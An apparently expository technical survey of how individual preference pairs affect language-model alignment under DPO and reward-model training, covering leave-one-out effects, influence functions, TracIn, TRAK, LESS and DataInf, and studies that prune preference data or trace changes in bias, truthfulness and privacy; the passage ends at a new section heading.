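# Which Preference Examples Change a Model's Alignment Behavior

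## What preference training does and what an example's effect means

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to adjust a language model to favor the better response in each pair. It usually comes late in the model's development. A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to follow instructions by imitating demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains on comparisons after that. By then it can already produce good and bad answers, and the comparisons mostly change how often it produces each kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time.

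Preference training shapes much of what people mean by a model's alignment, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Its datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and developers rarely know which ones produced a given behavior. If they knew, they could remove the pairs that do damage or collect more of the ones that help. Finding these pairs requires understanding what a single pair does during training and what it means for that pair to have an effect.

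A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Suppose the prompt asks for a description of Venice in three sentences, without the word "canal". The chosen response has three sentences and avoids the word. The rejected response is just as fluent and accurate but mentions the Grand Canal. The pair doesn't explain its label, so the model has to learn from the contrast between the two texts. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes nearly 20,000 similar pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o relaxed one constraint in each prompt, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original.

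### Two ways to train on pairs

The older method has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score r. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a much higher score for the chosen response gives a probability near one. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the labels in the dataset. In the second step, the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to a frozen reference model, normally the SFT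 model it started from, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning problem just described has an exact solution on paper: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues read this solution backwards. If a language model is the best possible one for some reward, then that reward must be

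r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the factor cancels. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the difference that remains is the implicit reward margin:

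m = β log( π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β log( π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) )

The margin measures how much more the trained model has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model, times β. The DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m)

and the loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs. Training needs nothing except the pairs, the model and the reference model's probabilities, which makes it cheap. In a comparison that *Tulu 3* reports, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one. PPO scored slightly lower, though its developers had not tuned it. The saving matters for the study of training examples, because the most direct evidence about an example comes from training again without it.

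### What one pair does to the model

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a pair moves the model's parameters. It takes two steps to derive. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the two π terms in m change with the parameters, and the gradient of m is β times the gradient of log π(y_c|x) minus the gradient of log π(y_r|x). Training moves against the gradient of the loss, which removes the minus sign, and each pair therefore contributes a step proportional to

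β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) )

The bracket is a direction: toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight between zero and one, and it depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses. (Readers who check this against the appendix of the DPO paper will find the sign inside σ reversed there. The paper's main text has it right, as do Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, who restate it.)

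| Margin m | Loss −log σ(m) | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At the first step of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a weight of one half. The weights then diverge as the margins change. A pair that reaches a margin of 3 keeps about a tenth of its initial weight and has little further effect on training. A pair stuck at −3 has about twenty times the weight of a pair at 3. The larger weight helps when the label is right and the model has yet to learn the distinction, but a mislabeled pair also keeps a large weight until the model fits the wrong label.

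A low weight late in training does not show that a pair was useless. The pair may have had its effect in the first few hundred steps, and a model trained without it might never have reached that margin. A given margin also requires a larger shift in the log-probability ratio when β is smaller. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained with β = 0.01, where a margin of 3 requires a shift of 300. They counted a pair as learned once its margin stayed above 0.4, but the weight at 0.4 is still 0.40, so "learned" pairs in a run like theirs continue to affect training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so the margin can grow while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls faster.

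### Where pairs come from

Human annotators labeled the early preference datasets. Anthropic's helpfulness dataset has 118,263 pairs and OpenAI's summarization dataset has 92,858, according to *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Human labeling is slow and expensive, so Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 instead. Their UltraFeedback dataset has 63,967 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

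Most experiments use a reduced version, UltraFeedback Binarized. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), each pair consists of the highest-scored response to a prompt, labeled as chosen, and a response picked at random from the other three, labeled as rejected. The training set has about 61,100 pairs. Because the rejected response can be anything from the runner-up to the worst of the four, the dataset mixes clear contrasts with near ties.

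The preference data for Tulu 3 follow the same recipe, with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. The dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs. The choice of judge made little difference in Tulu 3's tests. Five judges labeled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and the models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the benchmark suite.

A third source needs no judge, because it pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's and labels the strong model's as chosen. Dolci Think DPO, one of the datasets behind the Allen Institute's later Olmo 3 models, has 200,000 prompts, with every chosen response from Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and every rejected response from Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion. A companion dataset, Dolci Instruct DPO, combines pairs of this kind with judge-labeled pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning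 on the strong model's responses alone made the model worse, while training on the same responses paired with weaker ones improved it. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a similar result on reasoning tasks. One pass of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers lowered performance, but DPO with those answers as chosen and a 3-billion-parameter model's as rejected raised it to about the level that DPO reached with answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

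Results like these suggest that a model learns from the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. Pan and colleagues put more emphasis on the quality of the chosen response. In their experiments, performance improved when they raised the quality of the chosen responses and held the gap constant, but hardly changed when they fixed the chosen responses and varied the quality of the rejected ones. The two views still overlap. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which named the gap-based view, also found that the absolute quality of the chosen response matters, with gains that level off as it rises. And Pan and colleagues accept that a model learns nothing from DPO when the chosen and rejected responses look alike.

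### Training with the example and without it

The gradient describes a pair's contribution at one moment. The effect of a pair on the finished model is a comparison between two training runs. For a dataset D, a pair d and some measured quantity T, called the target:

effect of d = T(model trained on D) − T(model trained on D without d)

This is the leave-one-out effect. A negative value means the pair helped if T is a loss, and a positive value means it helped if T is a success rate. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define influence this way in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* and extend the definition to groups by leaving the whole group out of the second run.

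Measuring the exact leave-one-out effect of each of N pairs takes N + 1 training runs, one on all the pairs and one with each pair left out in turn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, call this infeasible in practice. For example, DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model took 10 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating it once for each of its 271,409 pairs would take about 310 years on the same hardware. This is why researchers are interested in influence scores, which estimate the effect from gradients without retraining.

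A second obstacle, which even an unlimited budget would not remove, is that training is partly random. The random seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, which makes the effect of an example a change in that distribution. The interesting change is usually in the average, but not always. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found images whose removal barely shifted the average output but changed its spread from run to run a good deal.

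The amount of random variation between training runs differs from one setup to another. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points between DPO runs with three different seeds. In *Tulu 3*, five seeds for supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model gave benchmark averages between 59.8 and 60.1, but three seeds for the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The error bars in papers usually measure the variation due to which test questions a benchmark contains, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one recipe with only the seed changed and found that variance from training was about twice the variance from test sampling.

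The effect of a single pair is tiny by comparison. The DPO stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think raised its score from 69.1 to 78.6 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Averaged over 200,000 pairs, the gain is less than 0.00005 points per pair. Repeated evaluations of an unchanged model on the same benchmark differ by about 1.2 points, roughly 25,000 times as much. Effects are not spread evenly, and a few pairs may matter far more than the average, but a pair's effect would have to be thousands of times the average to be detectable in one run.

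Averaging over many runs reduces the error slowly. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that the number of training runs needed grows with the inverse square of the target error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Fixing the seed and comparing two runs directly doesn't solve the problem, because the result is then specific to that seed. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared leave-one-out scores from models that differed only in their random initialization and found a correlation of about 0.04. An example that looked important under one initialization was little or no more likely than chance to look important under another.

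Experiments therefore add or remove groups of pairs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how clearly a group's effect stands out from the variation between random seeds. It compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of data, using models trained on hundreds of random halves of a dataset, with 20 or 40 seeds for each half. For image classifiers trained from scratch, the seed variance was 3.43 times as large as the data variance. For language models fine-tuned from a pretrained checkpoint, it was 0.19 times as large in one task and 0.39 times in another. Preference training also starts from a pretrained model, so the lower figures are probably the better guide, although none of these experiments used preference pairs. The effect of a group containing one percent of the dataset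 would stand out far less than the effect of half. Each language task also required 8,000 training runs, on models that are small by current standards.

The effect of removing a group of examples can differ from the sum of its members' individual effects. If two preference pairs teach the same distinction, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero because the other remains in the training data, but removing both may erase the behavior. A harmful group can also contain many harmless members, and the group's effect does not identify which ones they are.

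### Choosing the target

An effect is always an effect on some target, and studies of preference data mostly use three. The first is validation loss, the DPO loss averaged over pairs held out of training. It is cheap, and it registers changes too small to alter any answer the model gives. Its weakness is that it takes the held-out labels as the standard, errors included. (Gao and colleagues also use the term for the loss on one particular held-out pair, which serves them as a difficulty score, a number that ranks pairs by how hard the better response is to tell from the worse.)

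Validation loss can rise while the average margin, which seems to measure the same thing, improves. Zhang and colleagues continued training small models on the top third of their pairs by influence score. The loss on held-out pairs fell and then rose, while the average margin on those pairs kept growing. This can happen because widening an already wide margin barely lowers the loss. For example, if two pairs each have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If one margin rises to 5 and the other falls to −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss also doubles, to 0.66.

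Win rate against another model comes closer to what users would notice. Gao and colleagues had their models answer the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 and counted how often a reward model scored the answer above GPT-4 Turbo's. If the 805 outcomes are independent, the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The win rate also depends on the judge, and both human and automated judges tend to favor longer answers.

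The third target is the rate of one specific behavior, such as the share of harmful requests a model complies with or the share of formatting instructions it follows. It suits someone who has seen a model do something odd and wants to know which data caused it. Such a change may not show up at all in broad measures.

The same pairs can help a model on one target and harm it on another. The DPO stage raised the larger Olmo 3 Think model's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 6.7 points on AlpacaEval and lost 2.0 on IFEval. In Tulu 3, adding the constraint-breaking pairs improved IFEval markedly, but in one comparison of data mixtures it lowered the overall average from 62.27 to 61.99. That drop is no larger than the difference between two supervised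 fine-tuning runs of the same model with different seeds, so it may be noise. The developers kept the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and left them out for the 70-billion-parameter one.

A pair's effect also depends on the model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the same pair can help one model and harm another, which would limit the usefulness of any fixed list of good and bad examples. Their evidence comes from influence scores, not from retraining without those pairs.

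## Scoring pairs by their gradients

Influence scores need only the gradients of a trained model. The method comes from robust statistics, where it measured how much a single data point could change a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The effect of removing an example is hard to calculate directly, so the method gives the example slightly more weight and calculates how fast the target changes.

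### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose training finds the parameters θ that minimize the average loss on N examples. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example d:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(d, θ)

The gradient is zero at a minimum, whatever the value of ε:

(1/N) Σ ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(d, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term changes because the optimum moves, and it changes at the rate H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes ∇L(d). Therefore

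H · dθ/dε + ∇L(d) = 0, which gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

The target T moves with the parameters, and the chain rule gives its speed:

dT/dε = −∇T · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Every example starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing d means setting ε to −1/N. The leave-one-out effect, T with d minus T without it, is then approximately −(1/N) ∇T · H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

Papers disagree about the sign. Koh and Liang keep the minus, so when the target is a loss, a positive score marks a harmful example. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, follow them. Zhang and colleagues drop the minus, so their high scores mark helpful pairs. Anyone who reuses published scores should check this first, because sorting in the wrong direction deletes the best data. Here the target is validation loss and a positive score means that the pair helped. The factor 1/N is the same for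 every pair and can go:

score(d) = ∇L_val · H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

### The score of a preference pair

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is −β σ(−m) g, where m is the implicit reward margin and g is the gradient difference, ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x). The gradient of the validation loss has the same form, averaged over the validation pairs. Write it as −v, where v is the average of β σ(−m_j) g_j. This v is the validation direction, the direction in parameter space that lowers the validation loss fastest. The two minus signs cancel:

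score(d) = β σ(−m) · ⟨v, H⁻¹ g⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. Zhang and colleagues give the version in which H is the identity matrix, so a pair's score is its weight times the inner product of its gradient difference and the validation direction. A pair scores high if the model has yet to learn it and learning it would also widen the margins of the validation pairs. It scores below zero if learning it would narrow them. If the two responses have nearly the same gradient, g and the score are both close to zero, whichever response is labeled "chosen". The formula also covers reward models, where m is the difference between the two responses' rewards, g is the difference between the gradients of those rewards, and there is no β.

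The validation pairs have weights too, so late in training the validation direction depends mostly on the pairs the model still gets wrong, including mislabeled ones.

Relabeling a pair swaps its two responses, which turns g into −g and m into −m. To first order, relabeling has the combined effect of removing the original pair and adding the swapped one. Their weights, σ(−m) and σ(m), always sum to one, so relabeling raises the validation loss in proportion to β⟨v, H⁻¹g⟩ at any margin. But the effect of removal depends heavily on the margin. A pair fitted to a margin of 3 has a weight of only 0.05, so the formula predicts that relabeling it would move the target about twenty times as far as removing it.

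### What the curvature does

The Hessian measures curvature, which is how steeply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from the optimum in each direction. A small example shows why curvature matters. The model has two parameters, the validation direction is (1, 1), and β = 1. Pair A has a gradient difference of (4, 0), and pair B has one of (0, 2). Both pairs have a margin of zero, so each has a weight of one half.

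With identity curvature, A scores ½ × 4 = 2 and B scores ½ × 2 = 1. If the curvature is instead 8 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, dividing by it lowers A's score to ½ × 4/8 = 0.25 and leaves B's at 1, so B now ranks above A.

| Curvature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 2 | 1 |
| diag(8, 1) | 0.25 | 1 |
| diag(8, 1) plus damping of 10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Koh and Liang describe the curvature term as the resistance of the other training examples. Pair A has a large gradient along the first parameter, but moving that parameter would raise the loss on many other pairs, so the optimum hardly shifts. A standard approximation to the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, treats the margins as linear in the parameters. For the DPO loss it equals the average over training pairs of β² σ(m) σ(−m) g gᵀ, so curvature is high along a direction when many pairs have gradient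 differences along it and margins that are still small. If two thirds of the training pairs resemble A and one third resemble B, all at margin zero, the two curvatures are in the ratio of exactly 8 to 1. Pair A scores low in such a set because so many other pairs resemble it.

Leaving out the curvature (the Hessian) can also give a training example's estimated influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, so all the inner products were positive. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

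### Estimating the curvature of a large model

The derivation assumed that training ends at a unique minimum. The DPO loss has no finite minimum when the model is large enough to fit every label, because the loss keeps falling as the margins widen. Developers also stop training after a few passes at most. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and its inverse no longer has the meaning it had in the derivation.

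The usual repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which never has negative eigenvalues, and adds a constant λ, the damping, to every diagonal entry. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the repaired score measures the effect of starting from the final parameters and putting a little more weight on one example, while penalizing any change in the model's other outputs or in its parameters. This can differ from the effect of retraining without the example.

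The choice of damping λ can change how pairs rank, though papers often mention it only in passing. If λ is much larger than the curvature, dividing by G + λ is almost the same as dividing by a constant, so the score is nearly proportional to the plain inner product. In the example above, any λ greater than 6 puts A ahead of B again.

The second obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters, too many to store, let alone invert. But computing the score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector. Koh and Liang compute s = H⁻¹∇L_val once and take its inner product with the gradient of each training example. Methods differ in how they compute s.

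**Conjugate gradient** finds s by minimizing ½ sᵀHs − s · ∇L_val. Each iteration multiplies H by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require writing H down. An exact answer would take as many iterations as there are parameters, so users stop early and accept some error. Each iteration also properly needs all the training examples, so the computation grows with the dataset. Koh and Liang found that a stochastic method that samples one example per iteration was faster. Grosse and colleagues note that this method can still need thousands of iterations.

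**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead assumes that the curvature matrix has a simple structure. It treats layers as independent of each other, so it ignores all interaction between them. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients at the layer's output, which lets two small matrices replace one huge one. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights and a curvature block of 256 trillion entries, but each of the two small matrices has only about 16 million. A final step corrects the scale of the curvature along each direction the approximation identifies. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters and found it about as accurate as the iterative method while using a small fraction of the computation. They applied it only to the feed-forward layers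 and studied pretraining data, leaving fine-tuning for later work.

**DataInf** needs even less compute, and both Min and colleagues and the trustworthiness study described below rely on it. It inverts the curvature for each training example and averages the inverses, instead of inverting the average curvature, so it needs only inner products between gradients. The two results can differ a lot. In the training set that is two thirds like A and one third like B, DataInf with light damping makes the first direction only twice as stiff as the second instead of eight times, and A and B tie. The error grows with the number of parameters in a layer, which is why users pair DataInf with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices.

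**Identity curvature** avoids the problem by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix. The score is then the inner product of two gradients, often called gradient similarity. It doesn't account for how many other pairs push the same way, so it overrates pairs like A. Zhang and colleagues use it, but found it slow enough that they looked for substitutes that need less compute.

### Adding up the steps of a training run

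TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by estimating an example's effect one training step at a time. A step that uses only the example d, with learning rate η, changes the parameters by −η∇L(d), and the validation loss falls by about η ∇L_val · ∇L(d). TracIn scores d by adding up these amounts over every step that used it. If each step's loss change is measured exactly, the scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in validation loss over the run.

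For a preference pair, each term is η β σ(−m) ⟨v, g⟩, with the margin m and the gradients computed at that step. If the model learned a pair early, the sum still includes the steps when the pair's weight σ(−m) was near one half, whereas a score computed from the final model alone would be close to zero.

TracIn scores an example by its effect in one training run, which may differ from what would happen without the example. For example, it gives a positive score to both copies of a duplicated pair, even if removing either one would change nothing. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage because the copies matter together, but someone deciding which pairs to delete may disagree.

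Nobody stores the parameters after every step, so the practical version sums over a few saved checkpoints:

score(d) = Σ η_i ∇L_val(θ_i) · ∇L(d, θ_i)

This assumes that, between checkpoints, the model sees each example once and the learning rate stays constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints can reduce the accuracy of the estimate. The derivation also assumes one example per step and plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* calls unrealistic. It is easy to account for batches by splitting each step equally among the examples in the batch. Accounting for the optimizer is harder, because language models are almost always trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

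### Shrinking the gradients

A gradient has one entry for each trainable parameter, and comparing gradients across a whole dataset requires storing them. Random projection multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. This approximately preserves inner products, with errors that shrink as the projected vector gets longer. Min and colleagues used a related compression method to reduce each gradient of a reward model from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For a dataset as large as Tulu 3's 271,409 pairs, that would reduce storage from 43 terabytes to 70 gigabytes.

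TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines projection with a simplified curvature term. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, which turns a classifier into logistic regression with gradients as inputs. It then applies an existing, accurate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the projected gradients. To reduce the noise from random seeds, it averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Finally, it sets the smallest scores to zero.

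TRAK fits DPO with little change because the DPO loss is a logistic loss in the margin m. TRAK weights each example by one minus the probability that the model gives the correct label. For a preference pair, that probability is σ(m), so the weight is σ(−m), as in the influence formula. Park and colleagues drop two terms from the statistical formula: a factor that reduces the contribution of confidently classified examples to the curvature, and a correction for examples that strongly affect their own predictions. They report that neither term made much difference in their tests, which did not include preference training.

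Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step of TRAK adds. The leave-one-out formula adds little, but the linear approximation can add an error as large as the influence itself, and projection shrinks the scores unevenly. Their results imply that, with one projected dimension for every hundred parameters, the score of an example identical to the test point shrinks by a factor of about 100, while scores of unrelated examples shrink by a factor of about 10. The ratio between them therefore falls tenfold, but it was large enough in the models they analyzed that TRAK still separates strongly influential examples from weak ones, even though its exact ranking can be quite wrong. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas a fine-tuned language model has far more. If the conclusion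 carries over, a user can trust which examples are in the top group more than their order within it.

### LESS

LESS adapts TracIn to language-model fine-tuning. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) designed it to pick instruction-tuning examples for a particular skill, given a handful of demonstrations of that skill. They first train the model with LoRA for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and save a checkpoint after each epoch. At each checkpoint, instead of using each candidate's raw gradient, they compute its Adam update, project that update to 8,192 dimensions, and compare it with the average gradient of the demonstrations. Training on the top-scoring 5% of candidates often beat training on all of the roughly 270,000 examples.

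The warmup run breaks a circular dependency. Scoring an example requires checkpoints and Adam's running averages, and both depend on which examples the model trains on.

LESS also replaces the inner product with cosine similarity, which ignores the magnitude of the gradient vectors. Instruction tuning averages the loss over the tokens of a response, and short responses have larger gradients. Inner products therefore favored short examples, which hurt performance. DPO sums log-probabilities over a response instead of averaging them, so long responses may have larger gradients, and inner products could favor them instead.

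Cosine similarity removes the weight σ(−m) from a preference pair's score, because the weight only scales the pair's gradient and cosine similarity divides by the gradient's length. A pair that the model has thoroughly learned therefore scores the same as one it still gets wrong, provided their gradient differences point the same way. In the two-parameter example, A and B both score 0.71 under cosine similarity. The cancellation is exact for raw gradients, but with Adam's updates the weight does not cancel completely.

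### Pruning a reward model's data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used the full influence formula to clean preference data from TL;DR, OpenAI's dataset of human comparisons between summaries. To save computing power, they kept only the pairs with short summaries, about 8,500, and discarded the source texts, so their reward model had to judge each summary without seeing what it summarized. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, which left about 1.2 million trainable parameters, and computed influence on 100 validation pairs by conjugate gradient with a damping of 0.01. They ranked the training pairs by average influence, removed the most harmful, and retrained from the original checkpoint.

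Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, raising test accuracy by 1.5% over training on the full dataset. The gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the 95% interval around an accuracy in this range is about 3 percentage points either way, not counting variation between training runs. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset.

They compared the influence function with random removal and with gradient similarity, which is the same score with the curvature matrix set to the identity. Gradient similarity did about as well as random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than the influence function at finding helpful ones. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful, and to about 56% when they removed the 30% that the influence function rated most helpful.

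Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters for harmful pairs because it helps distinguish a surprising disagreement with the rest of the data from ordinary noise. The evidence for this is thin. The two methods agreed strongly about which pairs were worst, so it is odd that removing the worst pairs helped with only one of them, and the difference may be noise. The curvature estimate was also rough, since each step of conjugate gradient used a fresh sample of 20 training pairs, and Grosse and colleagues describe conjugate gradient as inherently a full-batch method. The drop to chance is much too large to be noise, and is good evidence that even the simplest gradient score can find pairs that a reward model depends on, at least in one small dataset.

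### Attributing changes in trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used influence scores to study model behavior. They trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then trained each model separately with PPO and with DPO, and tested the models after each stage.

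On average across models and methods, agreement with stereotyped statements rose by 150%, accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Toxicity hardly changed. The models improved only on the ethics test, where the share of wrong actions they failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. Most of the change in bias and truthfulness came from supervised fine-tuning, and most of the change in privacy came from PPO or DPO.

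To trace these changes to training examples, Li and colleagues computed DataInf scores using the language modeling loss for supervised fine-tuning and the DPO loss for DPO. PPO trains on responses that the model generates, so it has no fixed set of examples to score, and they used the reward model's training loss as a substitute. The evaluation set also consisted of pairs, each containing the model's output before a stage and its output after it. A training example scores high if its gradient agrees with the observed change.

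They then divided every score by the largest absolute score in its stage and took the average, which gives each stage a contribution between −1 and 1. For the two larger models and the three measures that got worse, the contributions were:

| Measure | Model | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical bias | Pythia-6.9B | 0.064 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Stereotypical bias | Llama-7B | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.027 |
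| Truthfulness | Pythia-6.9B | 0.021 | −0.017 | 0.025 |
| Truthfulness | Llama-7B | 0.075 | 0.036 | −0.018 |
| Privacy | Pythia-6.9B | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.124 |
| Privacy | Llama-7B | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.074 |

In five of the six rows, the contributions and the benchmarks identify the same stage. The exception is truthfulness on Pythia-6.9B, where DPO scores slightly higher than supervised fine-tuning. The match is looser for Pythia-2.8B, where PPO has the largest bias score and DPO has the largest truthfulness score.

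Li and colleagues take the general agreement as support for the method, but the averages are fragile. Because each stage's scores are divided by its most extreme one, a single outlier can shrink a whole stage's contribution. They acknowledge that a small average may mean that a few examples account for most of the effect. They also justify DataInf on the grounds that the losses are convex, but the DPO loss is convex as a function of the margin, not as a function of a neural network's weights.

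The evidence about individual pairs is mostly illustrative. Li and colleagues picked out pairs that looked harmful and then checked their scores, which mostly agreed with the researchers' intuition. One pair has a question about how to steal an identity and a chosen response that recommends malware. Reading the highest-scoring pairs first, whatever they contained, would have been a harder test. Li and colleagues also did not retrain the models without the high-scoring pairs, so the study does not show whether removing them would have made the models more trustworthy.

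### Choices that change the answer

Computing these scores requires choosing a checkpoint. Before DPO training starts, the scores depend only on the gradient differences, and by the end they mostly reflect the pairs that the model has not learned. Garima and colleagues found that in an image classifier, an early checkpoint revealed more mislabeled deer and frogs and a later one revealed more mislabeled trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. They also found that, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of a smaller network's training matched those from the full run better than scores from the last checkpoint did. They recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling fast.

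The choice of layers mainly affects how much compute the scoring takes, but it can also affect what the scores measure. Li and colleagues left out the first half of the layers in their two larger models and found their results largely unchanged. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, but that the middle layers responded to more abstract similarities and the first and last layers responded more to wording. The two findings concern different kinds of training, so leaving out layers may not be safe elsewhere. It would be a poor choice if the omitted layers were the ones that respond to the behavior being studied.

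Users can also save money by scoring with a smaller model than the one they plan to train. Xia and colleagues found that examples chosen with a small model worked well for larger models and other model families. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a pair's value depends on the model. Both could be right, since a selection can be good on average even if many individual pairs in it help one model and hurt another. Xia and colleagues tested their selections by training on them, but they did not use preference pairs.

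The validation set has the largest effect on the scores, because it defines what "helpful" means. Min and colleagues built one validation set in which the better response was always concise, and another, of only 171 pairs, in which it was free of flattery. They used these to search the same data for annotators' biases toward length and flattery. A small set can work if it isolates the behavior well, but its average gradient also reflects the topics and phrasing of its particular pairs. Zhang and colleagues worry about this kind of overfitting even with 3,000 validation pairs, and their truncated version of the score discards the highest-scoring pairs along with the lowest.

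A behavior such as complying with harmful requests is measured by counting answers, and a count has no gradient. The user therefore needs a smooth substitute, such as the log-probability of a particular compliant answer or the DPO loss on pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. The scores then estimate how each training pair affects the substitute, which may differ from how it affects the compliance rate. For example, if the model can comply in many different words, a pair that makes one compliant answer less likely may not change the rate.

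## Scoring pairs by the model's internal activations

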